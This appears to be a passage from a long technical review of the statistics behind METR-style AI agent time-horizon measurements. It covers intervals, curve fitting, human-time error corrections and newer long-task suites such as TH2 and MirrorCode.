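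On TH1.1, the intervals for o3 (74 to 201 minutes) and Opus 4.5 (170 to 729 minutes) overlap, but Opus 4.5 is clearly the better agent on tasks of this kind. If both intervals are treated as symmetric on a log scale, the agents are 2.2 standard errors apart with no correlation between their estimates, and 3.7 apart with a correlation of 0.7. By the same calculation, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are only 1.4 standard errors apart even with a correlation of 0.7, which is inconclusive and is not evidence that they are equal.

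When METR changed its software, it ran five models on the TH1 tasks with both Vivaria and Inspect. For o3, the horizon was 94 minutes [49, 171] with Vivaria and 78 minutes [39, 150] with Inspect. These intervals overlap too much to show a difference between the two. METR then compared the scores task by task, using a paired t-test, and found that o3 and GPT-4o had done significantly better with Vivaria.

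Pairing removed the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, which accounted for most of the width of o3's intervals. METR's test still treats every task as independent, so it somewhat understates the uncertainty if related tasks respond to the software in the same way. When Nguyen and Fithian compare ways of fitting the curve, they avoid this problem by calculating the difference for each of the 79 task families and treating each family as one observation.

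A bootstrap can also compare two agents. In each repetition, the evaluator draws one set of tasks, estimates both agents' horizons from it and records their ratio. The middle 95% of the ratios is a 95% confidence interval for the improvement. Readers cannot calculate this interval from METR's published ones because METR draws the samples separately for each agent. Separate draws don't affect either agent's own interval, but they don't preserve the correlation between the two estimates.

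### Why the growth rate is better known than any one horizon

To estimate how fast horizons are growing, METR fits a straight line to ln h against each model's release date. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by the slope of that line. If an easy set of tasks lengthens every agent's horizon by the same factor, ln h rises by the same amount for every agent and the slope doesn't change.

Agents tend to find the same tasks hard. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between models' results across tasks, so they had more confidence in the trend than in any single horizon. For 2019 to 2025, they estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with an interval from 166 to 240, or about 20% either way. The intervals for individual agents' horizons were wider, extending by about a factor of two.

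Measuring growth over a long period also makes the estimated rate less sensitive to an error in one model's horizon. Between GPT-2, with a horizon of two seconds, and o3, with 110 minutes, horizons doubled almost 12 times. If o3's true horizon were twice as long, the extra doubling would raise the average growth rate between the two models by only 9%. From GPT-4 in 2023 to Opus 4.5, horizons doubled about 6.5 times on TH1.1, so the same error in Opus 4.5's horizon would change the rate by 15%.

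| Period | TH1 doubling time | TH1.1 doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2023 | 165 days [129, 211] | 131 days [107, 161] |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR gave no intervals for the period since 2024. Kwa and colleagues had already warned that they had little confidence in a trend for 2024 and 2025 alone, because it rested on seven leading models. Their main interval does not reflect the effect of having so few models, because the bootstrap resamples tasks and runs but keeps the same models. They examined that effect separately.

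The TH1 and TH1.1 estimates of the doubling time since 2023 have overlapping intervals, but again that is weak evidence that they agree. TH1.1 kept 155 of the 170 tasks in TH1, so the two estimates share most of the error that comes from the choice of tasks. Each interval shows how much the doubling time might change with entirely new tasks. METR replaced only some of them, and the estimate still fell by a fifth. Horizons for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose, which made the trend line steeper. The two trends also used somewhat different sets of models.

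METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which can easily happen when there is no fixed rule for choosing tasks. The bootstrap does not account for this kind of change because it assumes that any new tasks would resemble the old ones. A suite written under different rules can therefore produce a trend outside the interval.

Errors that affect only some agents do not cancel either. METR researcher Tom Cunningham has pointed out that a consistent error in the estimated times of long tasks would distort the apparent acceleration in 2025, because it mostly affects recent agents. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but none of the variations accounted for possible bias from giving the hardest tasks to the strongest contractors.

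*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis of the TH1.1 data, puts the doubling time at about 4.3 months, with a 95% credible interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months. A credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model and its starting assumptions are right. This one is about 113 to 155 days, close to METR's interval, but it assumes steady exponential growth. Four models of growth fitted the data equally well but gave very different forecasts. A narrow interval for the doubling time is therefore weak evidence about when agents will reach month-long tasks.

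### How other evaluators report uncertainty

METR's intervals are wide partly because they cover more sources of error than most intervals do. Evaluations of AI agents in 2026 ranged from three runs per task in DMAIC-Bench to 20 in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. METR launches six runs per task, down from about eight in its 2025 paper. In the one-third pattern, that reduction widens the interval by only about 1%.

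A report with more runs per task may still account for less of the uncertainty. Bjarnason and colleagues found a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points for DeepSWE-preview, but this reflects only random variation between runs, because all ten runs used the same 500 tasks. Treating those tasks as a sample from a larger pool of similar tasks gives a standard error of about 2.1 points for a single run's score. For a suite of 30 long tasks run several times each, an estimate based only on repeated runs would badly understate the uncertainty.

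Results on the longest tasks often come as simple counts. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a forecasting newsletter's analysis, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview completed two of three AI research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours. The newsletter concludes that the model's 50% horizon probably exceeds 40 hours. Three tasks are weak evidence for that, since the Wilson interval for two successes in three attempts is 21% to 94%. An agent that succeeds on only 30% of such tasks would pass at least two of three about one time in five. Anthropic also chose the tasks, so they may differ from METR's in ways other than length.

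Cotra's count for Opus 4.6 is more informative because it covers 19 tasks. The agent solved 14 of them at least once. If the tasks are independent, the Wilson interval for the share of such tasks that the agent can sometimes solve is 51% to 88%. This is a weaker claim than a 12-hour horizon, but it does not require fitting a curve or extrapolating beyond the longest task.

Some evaluators report whether an agent meets a standard. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work and found that none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. An evaluator needs few tasks to reach such a verdict when every model falls far short. When a model comes close, the evaluator needs as much precision as for any other comparison, and the verdict may depend on one or two tasks.

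Counts and verdicts are most useful when the evaluator also publishes the result of every run, along with how long each task takes humans and which task family it belongs to. METR releases its data and analysis code, so Nguyen and Fithian, as well as ErnestScribbler, could recalculate its horizons under different assumptions without running any agents.

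## Reanalyses: curve choice, human-time error and influential tasks

An agent's horizon can change a great deal when only the analysis changes. The same Claude Opus 4.6 runs have produced 50% horizons of 14.5, 12, 9, 7 and 5 hours. Most reasonable changes to the analysis shorten the strongest agents' 50% horizons, and many lengthen their 80% horizons. The long-run doubling time hardly changes.

### Slopes that come out too shallow

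The 14.5-hour figure came from a mistake. METR's program was supposed to find the horizon and slope that best matched an agent's results. Instead, it maximised

C × (log-likelihood) − β²

The log-likelihood measures how well the curve matches the results, and the β² term penalises steep slopes. Statisticians often add such a penalty, called regularisation, to stop a model from fitting noise. But METR found no good reason to pull the slopes towards zero, and at its setting of C = 10 the penalty was strong enough to flatten every curve. On 3 March 2026, METR raised C to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible. The correction cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon to 11 hours 59 minutes and those of other recent agents by up to 20%.

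A strong agent passes most of the suite, so its results mainly determine the left-hand part of the curve. A flatter curve through the same successes falls to 50% at a longer task length, which lengthens the horizon. For a weak agent, the failures determine the right-hand part, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a shorter task length. The mistake therefore overstated the 50% horizons of strong agents and understated those of weak ones. It also made 80% horizons too short for nearly all agents.

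Failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve too. Agents occasionally fail tasks that take a person a minute, but the logistic curve assigns such failures almost no probability. METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

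The fit produces this odd result because it penalizes a curve more heavily for failures that the curve predicts to be rare. On a one-minute task, the 12-hour curve predicts failure about once in 50 runs, and the steeper 9-hour curve roughly once in 400. A few failures at that length give the steeper curve a large penalty, so the program selects a shallower one, which crosses 50% at a task length three hours longer. No other agent's horizon fell much in this test, probably because Opus 4.6's horizon was the closest to the suite's longest tasks, where there are few tasks to constrain the curve.

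### Half-life, Weibull and other curves

The logistic curve describes difficulty and includes no account of how an agent fails. A simple account is that the agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of human work. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance:

p = 2^(−t/h)

In the half-life curve, the 50% horizon, h, is the half-life. An agent with a half-life of 12 hours has a 5.6% chance of failing in each hour's worth of work, and its 80% horizon is 0.32h, or 3.9 hours. The curve always makes the 50% horizon about three times the 80% horizon. The ratio was four to six in METR's 2025 data and is about ten for Opus 4.6, so a single constant failure rate does not describe these agents.

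The Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts, adds a shape parameter, κ:

p = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

When κ is 1, this is the half-life curve. When κ is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has not failed in the first few hours is less likely to fail in the next hour. The table compares three curves with the same 12-hour horizon. The logistic slope of 0.6 is close to the one METR fitted to Opus 4.6.

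| Human time | Logistic, β = 0.6 | Weibull, κ = 0.5 | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 82% | 94% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 48 hours | 30% | 25% | 6% |
| 160 hours | 17% | 8% | 0.01% |

The logistic and Weibull curves nearly coincide over the range that METR's suite covers. At 30 hours, the length of its longest tasks, they differ by three percentage points, and an evaluator would need about 1,800 independent tasks of that length to tell them apart with 80% power. At 160 hours, about a month's work, one curve gives twice the success rate of the other, so 105 tasks would be enough. That is still far more month-long tasks than anyone is likely to build.

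A κ below 1 could come from differences between tasks just as well as from agents recovering from their errors or settling into a task. Suppose an agent's half-life is 3 hours on half the tasks and 48 hours on the rest. It passes 73% of three-hour tasks, 45% of 12-hour ones and 25% of 48-hour ones. A single half-life that matched the 45% would give only 4% at 48 hours. The average hourly failure rate falls because the successes on longer tasks come almost entirely from the easier kind, even though the hourly rate on any one task stays constant. The data also record only whether each run succeeded, so they can't show when an agent went wrong.

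METR tried the Weibull curve and about ten other methods on Opus 4.6. Some kept the logistic shape but allowed for more failures on easy tasks, for example by capping the predicted success rate at 99.5%. The Cauchy curve has much thicker tails than the logistic, so it predicts more such failures. Other methods assumed almost nothing about the curve's shape and averaged the success rates on tasks of similar length. Across the reasonable methods, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2. Across recent agents, the alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

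The shared slope, which best predicted results on left-out task families, gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of a little over 8 hours. METR had first tried moving each agent's slope only part of the way towards the average, and predictions kept improving as the slopes moved closer to it. Eight hours is probably a better estimate than 12, but the test covers all agents and task lengths, and most of the tasks are short, so it can't rule out that the newest agents have shallower slopes on day-long work. The Weibull curve, local averaging and most versions of the logistic curve predicted results about equally well, so the data give little reason to choose among them.

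### How a few tasks can decide a result

About 15% of METR's tasks are public: one of the 66 tasks lasting seconds, 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks and all five RE-Bench tasks. METR recalculated every horizon using only the private tasks. Most agents' 50% horizons rose or fell by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Nearly all of that drop came from RE-Bench. The table shows the public tasks that the previous model, Opus 4.5, did not always solve.

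| Public task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: training a small chat model by reinforcement learning | 0% | 100% |
| RE-Bench: code-contest inference in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| RE-Bench: small scaling law | 25% | 86% |
| RE-Bench: repairing an embedding | 50% | 100% |
| HCAST: symbolic regression, level 2 | 0% | 83% |
| HCAST: local research, "which does worse" | 0% | 0% |

One explanation would be that the model had seen the public tasks in training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. In RE-Bench tasks, the goal is to get the best possible score on some measure, such as a program's speed, and Opus 4.6 is particularly good at that kind of work. METR therefore thinks that the high scores are genuine and that the drop illustrates how noisy an estimate from so few tasks is. The eight-hour human times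 for the RE-Bench tasks are only time limits, so the tasks that most influence this horizon have some of the least certain lengths in the suite.

*How to game the METR plot*, a forum post from December 2025, had warned of something similar. That year's leading agents had horizons of one to four hours, and METR's original suite had only 14 tasks in that range. The HCAST paper describes the topic of every task, and most of those 14 were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering. An AI company could buy or generate training data on those topics, and one or two extra successes could make its agent's measured horizon much longer. This might happen unintentionally, since companies want those skills anyway. The post added that success on the RE-Bench tasks, through luck or overfitting, would probably help even more.

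The post also questioned the choice of curve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours, but its 50% horizon was 59 minutes because it passed none of the six tasks lasting two to four hours. With the curve's slope fixed at 0.7, the post's author could reproduce METR's exponential trend from each model's overall accuracy, without knowing which tasks it had passed. The author argued that the trend therefore follows almost automatically from the assumed curve.

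A METR employee, speaking personally, replied that other curves produce the same trend, and posted a deliberately silly one that did. The employee attributed this to the tasks being spread fairly evenly on a log scale and models' raw scores having risen at a steady rate. METR's tasks span nearly 17 doublings, from one second to 30 hours, so on an evenly spread suite each doubling of the horizon corresponds to roughly 6 percentage points of accuracy. Another commenter had dropped the logistic curve and estimated the success rate at each task length from nearby tasks only. The intervals widened somewhat, and the trend stayed about the same.

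The author accepted that the choice of curve mattered little. The trend isn't a tautology, because a year without progress in accuracy would have flattened it. But the worry about training remains, because METR's private-task comparison can detect that a company trained on the public tasks, but not that it trained on the same topics as the private ones. A co-author of METR's 2025 paper agreed in the comments that the number and distribution of tasks were among the metric's biggest limitations.

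### Correcting for errors in the human times

METR's fit ignores the random errors in its human times. These errors weaken the measured relation between task length and success, which flattens the fitted curve. This raises a strong agent's 50% horizon and lowers its 80% horizon, much as the regularization mistake did.

METR estimated the size of this bias by SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". Nobody can remove the errors from the recorded times, but anyone can add more and see what happens. METR multiplied each time by a random factor whose spread matched the known noise, doing this 200 times at each of several noise levels, and refitted the curve every time. Let λ be the amount of added noise, where λ = 1 means as much again as the data already contain. METR then fitted

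h(λ)/h(0) = exp(γλ)

Setting λ to −1 gives the horizon expected from error-free times, h(0) × exp(−γ). For Opus 4.6, one extra dose of noise lengthened the horizon by a factor of about 1.57 on average. The adjusted horizon is therefore 12 hours divided by 1.57, or 7 hours 38 minutes.

| Curve fitted to Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon before | 50% after | 80% horizon before | 80% after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
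| Logistic, own slope | 11.9 hours | 7.6 hours | 70 min | 76 min |
| Logistic, success capped at 99.5% | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours | 77 min | 85 min |
| Logistic, shared slope | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours | 96 min | 90 min |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours | 68 min | 74 min |

The "before" columns are calculated from METR's adjusted figures and rounded percentage changes. After the adjustment, the four curves give much closer estimates of the 50% horizon. The shared slope hardly changes, which is another point in its favour.

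On average, the correction lowers Opus 4.6's logistic horizon by 25% to 40%, depending on whether the public tasks are included. But in individual simulations, the extra noise sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%, so METR cannot rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%. SIMEX also extrapolates a trend beyond the data, and its estimate depends on specifying the size and form of the noise correctly. For agents before Opus 4.5, the correction made little difference to the 50% horizon.

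METR also ran a cruder check that needs no model of the noise. It reduced every human time above eight hours to eight, because it thought several of those tasks take at least that long. Recent agents' 50% horizons fell by only 10% to 15%, and some stayed above eight hours, so large overestimates of human time on long tasks are not the main reason for the high horizons. However, any horizon above eight hours in this check is entirely an extrapolation, because no task has a human time longer than that.

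Several of these corrections can apply at once. With private tasks only and the SIMEX adjustment, Opus 4.6's horizon is between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes on all four curves. That is near the lower end of the published interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, though METR is right that each reasonable choice by itself generally keeps the estimate inside that interval.

At least one correction raises horizons instead of lowering them. In a reanalysis published on 29 November 2026, ErnestScribbler accounted for the failed human attempts that METR discards, which raised horizons by 28% to 47%. If that increase and the SIMEX reduction both applied in full to Opus 4.6, its horizon would be between 23% lower and 10% higher than published. Nobody has made both corrections in one model, and they may overlap.

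The 14% widening of ErnestScribbler's intervals isn't directly comparable with the possible 40% reduction, because the 14% measures how much more the estimate scatters, while SIMEX estimates how far its centre has moved. An interval can also miss an error that all the human times share. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

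### What the doubling time survives

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. The SIMEX correction has a similarly small effect on the long trend. Opus 4.6's horizon is more than seven doublings above GPT-4's on TH1.1, so cutting it by 36% removes about 0.6 of a doubling and lengthens the average doubling time by 9%.

The same correction matters much more over a shorter period. Opus 4.6 is about 2.6 doublings above o3, so removing 0.6 doublings lengthens the doubling time between those two models by a third. The human-time errors therefore don't overturn the long-term trend, but they weaken the evidence that progress sped up in 2025 and early 2026.

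Changing the definition of the horizon can greatly change the growth rate. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines it as the longest task length at which the agent is still more reliable than METR's human contractors, which is where the two fitted curves cross. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while the ordinary 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. Some of the difference follows from the geometry of the curves. If the agent's slope is β_a and the humans' is β_h, and neither changes, the crossing point moves β_a/(β_a − β_h) times as fast as the agent's 50% horizon. Slopes of 0.8 and 0.58 would produce the observed ratio of 3.6. The measure is therefore very sensitive to the human slope, and so to METR's pay scheme.

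Even with the usual definition, a well-measured doubling time does not show whether growth is speeding up. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, from February 2026, fitted an item-response model, which gives each agent an ability and each task a difficulty, and allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. The reanalysis tried four curves for the growth of ability over time. A linear rise in ability corresponds to an exponentially growing horizon, the quadratic and power-law curves allow faster growth, and the saturating curve levels off. All four predicted left-out results about equally well, but they gave different dates for when the 50% horizon would reach one month.

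| Growth of ability | Mean date for a one-month horizon | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 |
| Power-law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 |
| Saturating | almost never reached | none given |

Kwa replied that METR has data going back to GPT-2 in 2019 and that some of these shapes would probably fit the earlier years badly. The author refitted all four to the full record, and the fits still differed very little. METR's results page reports that an exponential trend fits the 2019 to 2025 data much better than linear or hyperbolic growth. "Linear" there means that horizons gain a fixed number of hours each year, which is much slower than the exponential growth in the table's "linear" row. METR also sees no sign of a slowdown and points out that a levelling-off curve fitted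 before any slowdown can put the ceiling almost anywhere. METR's case against straight-line growth in hours is strong, but it doesn't settle whether growth is exponential or somewhat faster.

In March 2026, Cotra guessed that agents would have horizons of over 100 hours on METR's kind of software task by the end of the year, a more aggressive prediction than any of the three dated forecasts.

### The dispute over 80% horizons

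The February reanalysis also argued that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. It distinguished two meanings of "80% horizon". The "typical" horizon is the task length at which the agent passes a task of average difficulty 80% of the time. The "marginal" horizon is the task length at which the agent's average success rate over all tasks of that length is 80%.

Suppose an agent passes typical three-hour tasks 80% of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1. A third of three-hour tasks are easier, with odds 12 times as high, and a third are harder, with odds one-twelfth as high. The agent passes 98% of the easier tasks and 25% of the harder ones, so its average across all three-hour tasks is 68%. Its typical 80% horizon is three hours, but its marginal 80% horizon, the task length at which its average pass rate is 80%, is shorter. The two definitions agree at 50%, because the easier tasks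 raise the average as much as the harder ones lower it.

Someone giving an agent a new task needs the marginal figure. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the reanalysis estimated a marginal figure of 0.8 minutes and a typical figure of 21 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15 minutes.

Kwa and Alexander Barry, the statistician who wrote METR's March note, agreed that the marginal horizon is the right one but denied that METR reports the typical horizon. METR fits its curve to all runs at each length, on easy and hard tasks together, so the spread in difficulty already flattens the slope and shortens the 80% horizon. Barry had built a Bayesian model using the marginal definition, and it gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading agents.

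He suspected that the two models disagreed because of the tasks with estimated times. If someone records a two-hour task as taking ten hours, agents will find it surprisingly easy for its stated length. The reanalysis treated such discrepancies as real differences in difficulty, whereas Barry handled the estimated tasks separately. The author withdrew the claim that METR computes the typical horizon, but doubted that METR's figure is exactly the marginal horizon either. He concluded that estimates at 80% depend heavily on the modeller's starting assumptions.

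METR's later tests are evidence against a tenfold overstatement. Local averaging estimates the marginal success rate almost directly, because it averages results on tasks near a given length. For Opus 4.6, it gave an 80% horizon of about 67 minutes before any noise correction, close to the logistic curve's 70. Several other curves gave longer horizons, and METR guesses that removing the noise in human times would add about 20%. However, using only private tasks shortened the 80% horizons of many recent agents. The published figures may well be off by a factor of two, and are more likely too short than too long.

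The 80% horizons are weaker measurements than the 50% horizons. As METR acknowledged in January, a curve with two parameters cannot fit results on short and long tasks separately. If an agent starts passing more of the very long tasks, its curve can become shallower, which can shorten its 80% horizon even if it does no worse on short tasks.

### Stretches where longer tasks are no harder

All the logistic fits assume that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption. In their item-response model, agent j passes task i with probability

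σ(α_j − βθ_i)

where α_j is the agent's ability and θ_i the task's difficulty. The average difficulty of tasks with human time t is f(log₂ t), and f is a spline, a flexible curve that here may bend but never fall. The model also lets tasks and families vary around that average and allows for the agreement between repeated runs. A simpler version keeps the spline but gives all tasks of the same length the same difficulty.

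They fitted both versions to 26 AI systems and tested them on task families left out of the fit. One of their four scores depends only on the estimated horizon. For the 50% horizon, it gives a penalty of half a point for each failure on a task shorter than the agent's horizon and each success on a longer one. Combining the four scores with three ways of weighting the tasks gave 12 comparisons. Both spline models did better than the shared-slope logistic curve in all 12, and the shared-slope curve did better than METR's separate slopes in 11. For most individual agents, the differences were too small to be clear.

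The improvement came mainly from agents with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so a small gain in ability can move an agent's horizon across that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases on METR's chart. Some agents' new horizons fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest agents, the logistic and spline curves nearly coincide, so the small rise in difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes has little effect on the estimates that matter for multi-day work.

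Nguyen and Fithian plotted the agents' abilities, rescaled but not converted into hours, and the results matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996). METR's chart may therefore track a general ability score more closely than it tracks time. That would help explain why the trend looks smooth through a range where human time is only weakly related to difficulty.

They warn that difficulty could become unusually flat or steep again beyond the present 30-hour limit, and that checks based on a straight-line model would not detect it. Suppose difficulty rose only a quarter as fast per doubling of task length between one day and several weeks. A gain in ability that normally doubles the horizon would then multiply it by 16. An agent could go from day-long to three-week tasks with the same improvement that took an earlier one from two hours to four.

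## Test suites built from tasks that take days or weeks

Only longer tasks can show whether difficulty keeps rising at the same rate beyond 30 hours of human time. Evaluators built several suites of such tasks in 2026. METR's TH2 extends the time-horizon method to much longer tasks and adds some that call for judgement. MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, asks an agent to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. Both suites rely mainly on estimates of how long the tasks would take humans.

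### METR's second suite

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) said it was building longer tasks because most of those behind its first horizons took contractors eight hours or less. Kinniment and colleagues published results from the new suite on 20 November, covering public models and the abilities most relevant to speeding up AI research. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal puts the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months.

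That is a doubling time of about 110 days, between TH1.1's figures of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. It also roughly fits the old suite's result for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added to its chart nine months before it published the TH2 results. Nine months at the new rate is 2.5 doublings, which would turn the published horizon of 12 hours into 68 hours, and the shared-slope curve's 8.4 hours into 48. The second projection is closer to "about a working week", but both are rough because they use publication dates rather than release dates.

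Faisal also reports that METR estimated most of the suite's human times instead of measuring them. This has little effect on precision if the estimates err in different directions. With a slope of 0.6, one pass-or-fail outcome near the horizon has a variance of 4/0.6², or 11.1, on the scale of ln h. The error in an estimated time adds about 1.05², or 1.1, to that variance, which widens the interval by only 5%.

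An error shared by all the estimates matters more, especially for the recent trend. If the estimates for week-long tasks are all twice the true times, an agent with a reported horizon of 40 hours has a true horizon of 20. Its gain over Opus 4.6, which has a horizon of 12 hours, shrinks from 1.74 doublings to 0.74, so a doubling time of 3.6 months between the two agents becomes 8.5 months. Over the whole period since GPT-4, whose horizon on TH1.1 was 3.5 minutes, the same error lengthens the average doubling time by only 12%.

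TH2 also includes open-ended tasks that no program can score. In one, agents designed new AI evaluations, and METR staff graded the designs. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of them useful. In another, agents scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Yet on the design task, according to Faisal, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 received a grade that METR calls "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". Both findings can be true if a design can be just above the bar and still not be worth using. The grades also show progress that a count of useful designs would have missed, because that count would have been zero in both years.

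A count of zero is hard to interpret when there are few attempts, and Faisal says the suite has few judgement tasks. Zero useful designs out of ten would be compatible with a true success rate as high as 26%, and zero out of 30 would be compatible with a rate of nearly 10%. Adding attempts takes a lot of work because someone has to read every design. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the report, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

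How developers train models is a reason to expect agents to lag on this kind of work. Developers train models on coding and mathematics problems by rewarding answers that a program can check. Rewarding a good choice of research direction is harder, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. A work-week horizon on checkable software tasks is therefore poor evidence of a work-week horizon on research planning.

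### MirrorCode

In a MirrorCode task, an agent has to write a program that produces exactly the same output as an existing one. It can run the existing program from the command line but has no access to the source code or the internet. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes 25 target programs, including Unix utilities, interpreters, compression software and bioinformatics tools. The new program has to pass a set of end-to-end tests, some of which the agent never sees, so it can't pass by storing the expected outputs in a table.

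This design avoids some common faults of long tasks. The original program shows that a solution exists, and its output determines what counts as correct, so nobody has to write a specification for a month of work or read the finished code to score it. The design also limits what the suite can measure, because an agent that is unsure how a command should behave can run the original to find out, which people doing new work cannot do.

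In Epoch AI's best-known result, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. The work took 14 hours and cost $251. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks.

The estimated time for a person is 80 to 680 hours, with a geometric mean of 233. Each end of the range is a factor of 2.9 from that mean, which is close to the 80% range for a single successful baseline on METR's tasks. As an 80% range, this would be an impressively precise guess, but nobody has timed a person on a task this long to check it. At METR's base rate of $100 an hour, one attempt by a person would cost $8,000 to $68,000, at least 30 times as much as the agent's run.

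The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only one that involved a rarely used command for editing date annotations. No agent solved the task under the exact-match rule, which requires passing every test, though Epoch AI considers the result near-perfect. With so many tests, this rule is very sensitive to small faults, so an agent that became slightly more careful could appear much more capable. If a program had an independent 99.9% chance of passing each of the 2,001 tests, it would pass all of them only 14% of the time. At 99.99%, it would do so 82% of the time.

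Opus 4.7 led the benchmark with 56%, and every model failed the most complex tasks, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. The developers estimated that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that those models could rebuild only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

With only 25 programs, the 56% could be off by as much as 19 percentage points either way, if the programs are a random sample of their kind. The improvement over the previous year is better established because both generations of models were tested on the same programs. The 26-point rise is six or seven more programs solved, which is just enough for statistical significance if the newer model also solved every program that the older ones could.

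For its current leaderboard, Epoch AI leaves out the smallest programs and uses the other 15. An agent has to rebuild each one in two programming languages, usually Go and Ada, which makes 30 tasks, and it gets three attempts at each task. The two versions of a program are similar tasks because the agent has to work out the same behaviour both times. If the correlation between the two versions is 0.5, the 30 tasks count as 20 independent tasks, and if it is 0.8, they count as about 17.

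Each attempt on the leaderboard may use up to 10 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and last up to seven days. Epoch AI's original experiments had no time limit, and one run on a large program lasted 19 days. The new limit counts an attempt as a failure even if it would have succeeded with more time. The eight-hour limit on METR's contractors has the same drawback. A time limit also makes the score depend partly on how fast a company's servers run the model.

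Many of the target programs are open source, so models have probably seen their code in training. Epoch AI screened for signs of memorisation. Agents rebuilt several programs with no such signs and failed to rebuild some that had them. Memory therefore can't explain all the results, but Epoch AI doesn't rule out that it raised the scores. Only three of the 25 programs remain private, so a comparison between public and private programs would probably miss even a 30-percentage-point advantage on the public ones.

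An agent should pass some month-long tasks well before its horizon reaches a month. With a horizon of 40 hours and a slope of 0.6, for example, it should pass 26% of tasks that take 233 hours and 15% of those that take 680. Opus 4.7's result on gotree is therefore not enough to conclude that it has a horizon of weeks. Rebuilding a program that anyone can run may also be easier for agents than other work that takes humans equally long, in which case the MirrorCode horizon really would be longer than the TH2 one. Choosing between these explanations would require agents' results on both suites and measured human times for some of the programs.

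### Many runs in one large environment

Some long tasks are so expensive to build that an evaluator has only one of them, such as a simulated company network with dozens of computers that an agent has to break into and take over. If the agent succeeds in ten runs out of ten, the Wilson interval for its success rate on that network is 72% to 100%. But the evaluator has tested only one network of that kind. Even if the agent would either always succeed or always fail on any given network, the interval for the share of such networks it can take over would be 21% to 100%, and a hundred more runs on the same network would not narrow it.

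Repeated runs on the same network can show whether success was a fluke, how much time and money it usually takes, and whether the agent finds different routes through the network or repeats the same one. A single realistic network may also be enough to show that a dangerous ability exists. But these runs can't show how often the agent would succeed on other networks.

Comparisons between agents have the same limit. If an older agent fails all ten runs and a newer one passes all ten, the difference on this network is almost certainly not due to chance. But the whole difference may come from one step, such as recognising a particular misconfigured server. On a network without that step, the two agents might do equally well.

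A fault in the environment also affects every run. If the builders accidentally leave an administrator's password in a public folder, all ten runs may succeed because of it. The results would look consistent, and no statistical test would reveal the fault. In a suite of 30 separate environments, one such password would change the success rate by about three percentage points at most. Anyone with only one environment should therefore spend more on inspecting it than on extra runs.

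### The cost of building, checking and running

At METR's bounty price, a 40-hour task costs $12,000 to build and a 160-hour task costs $48,000. A new task as long as gotree would cost between $24,000 and $204,000. MirrorCode avoids most of this cost by using programs that other people have already written, though its developers still had to prepare tests, isolate the agents and screen for memorisation.

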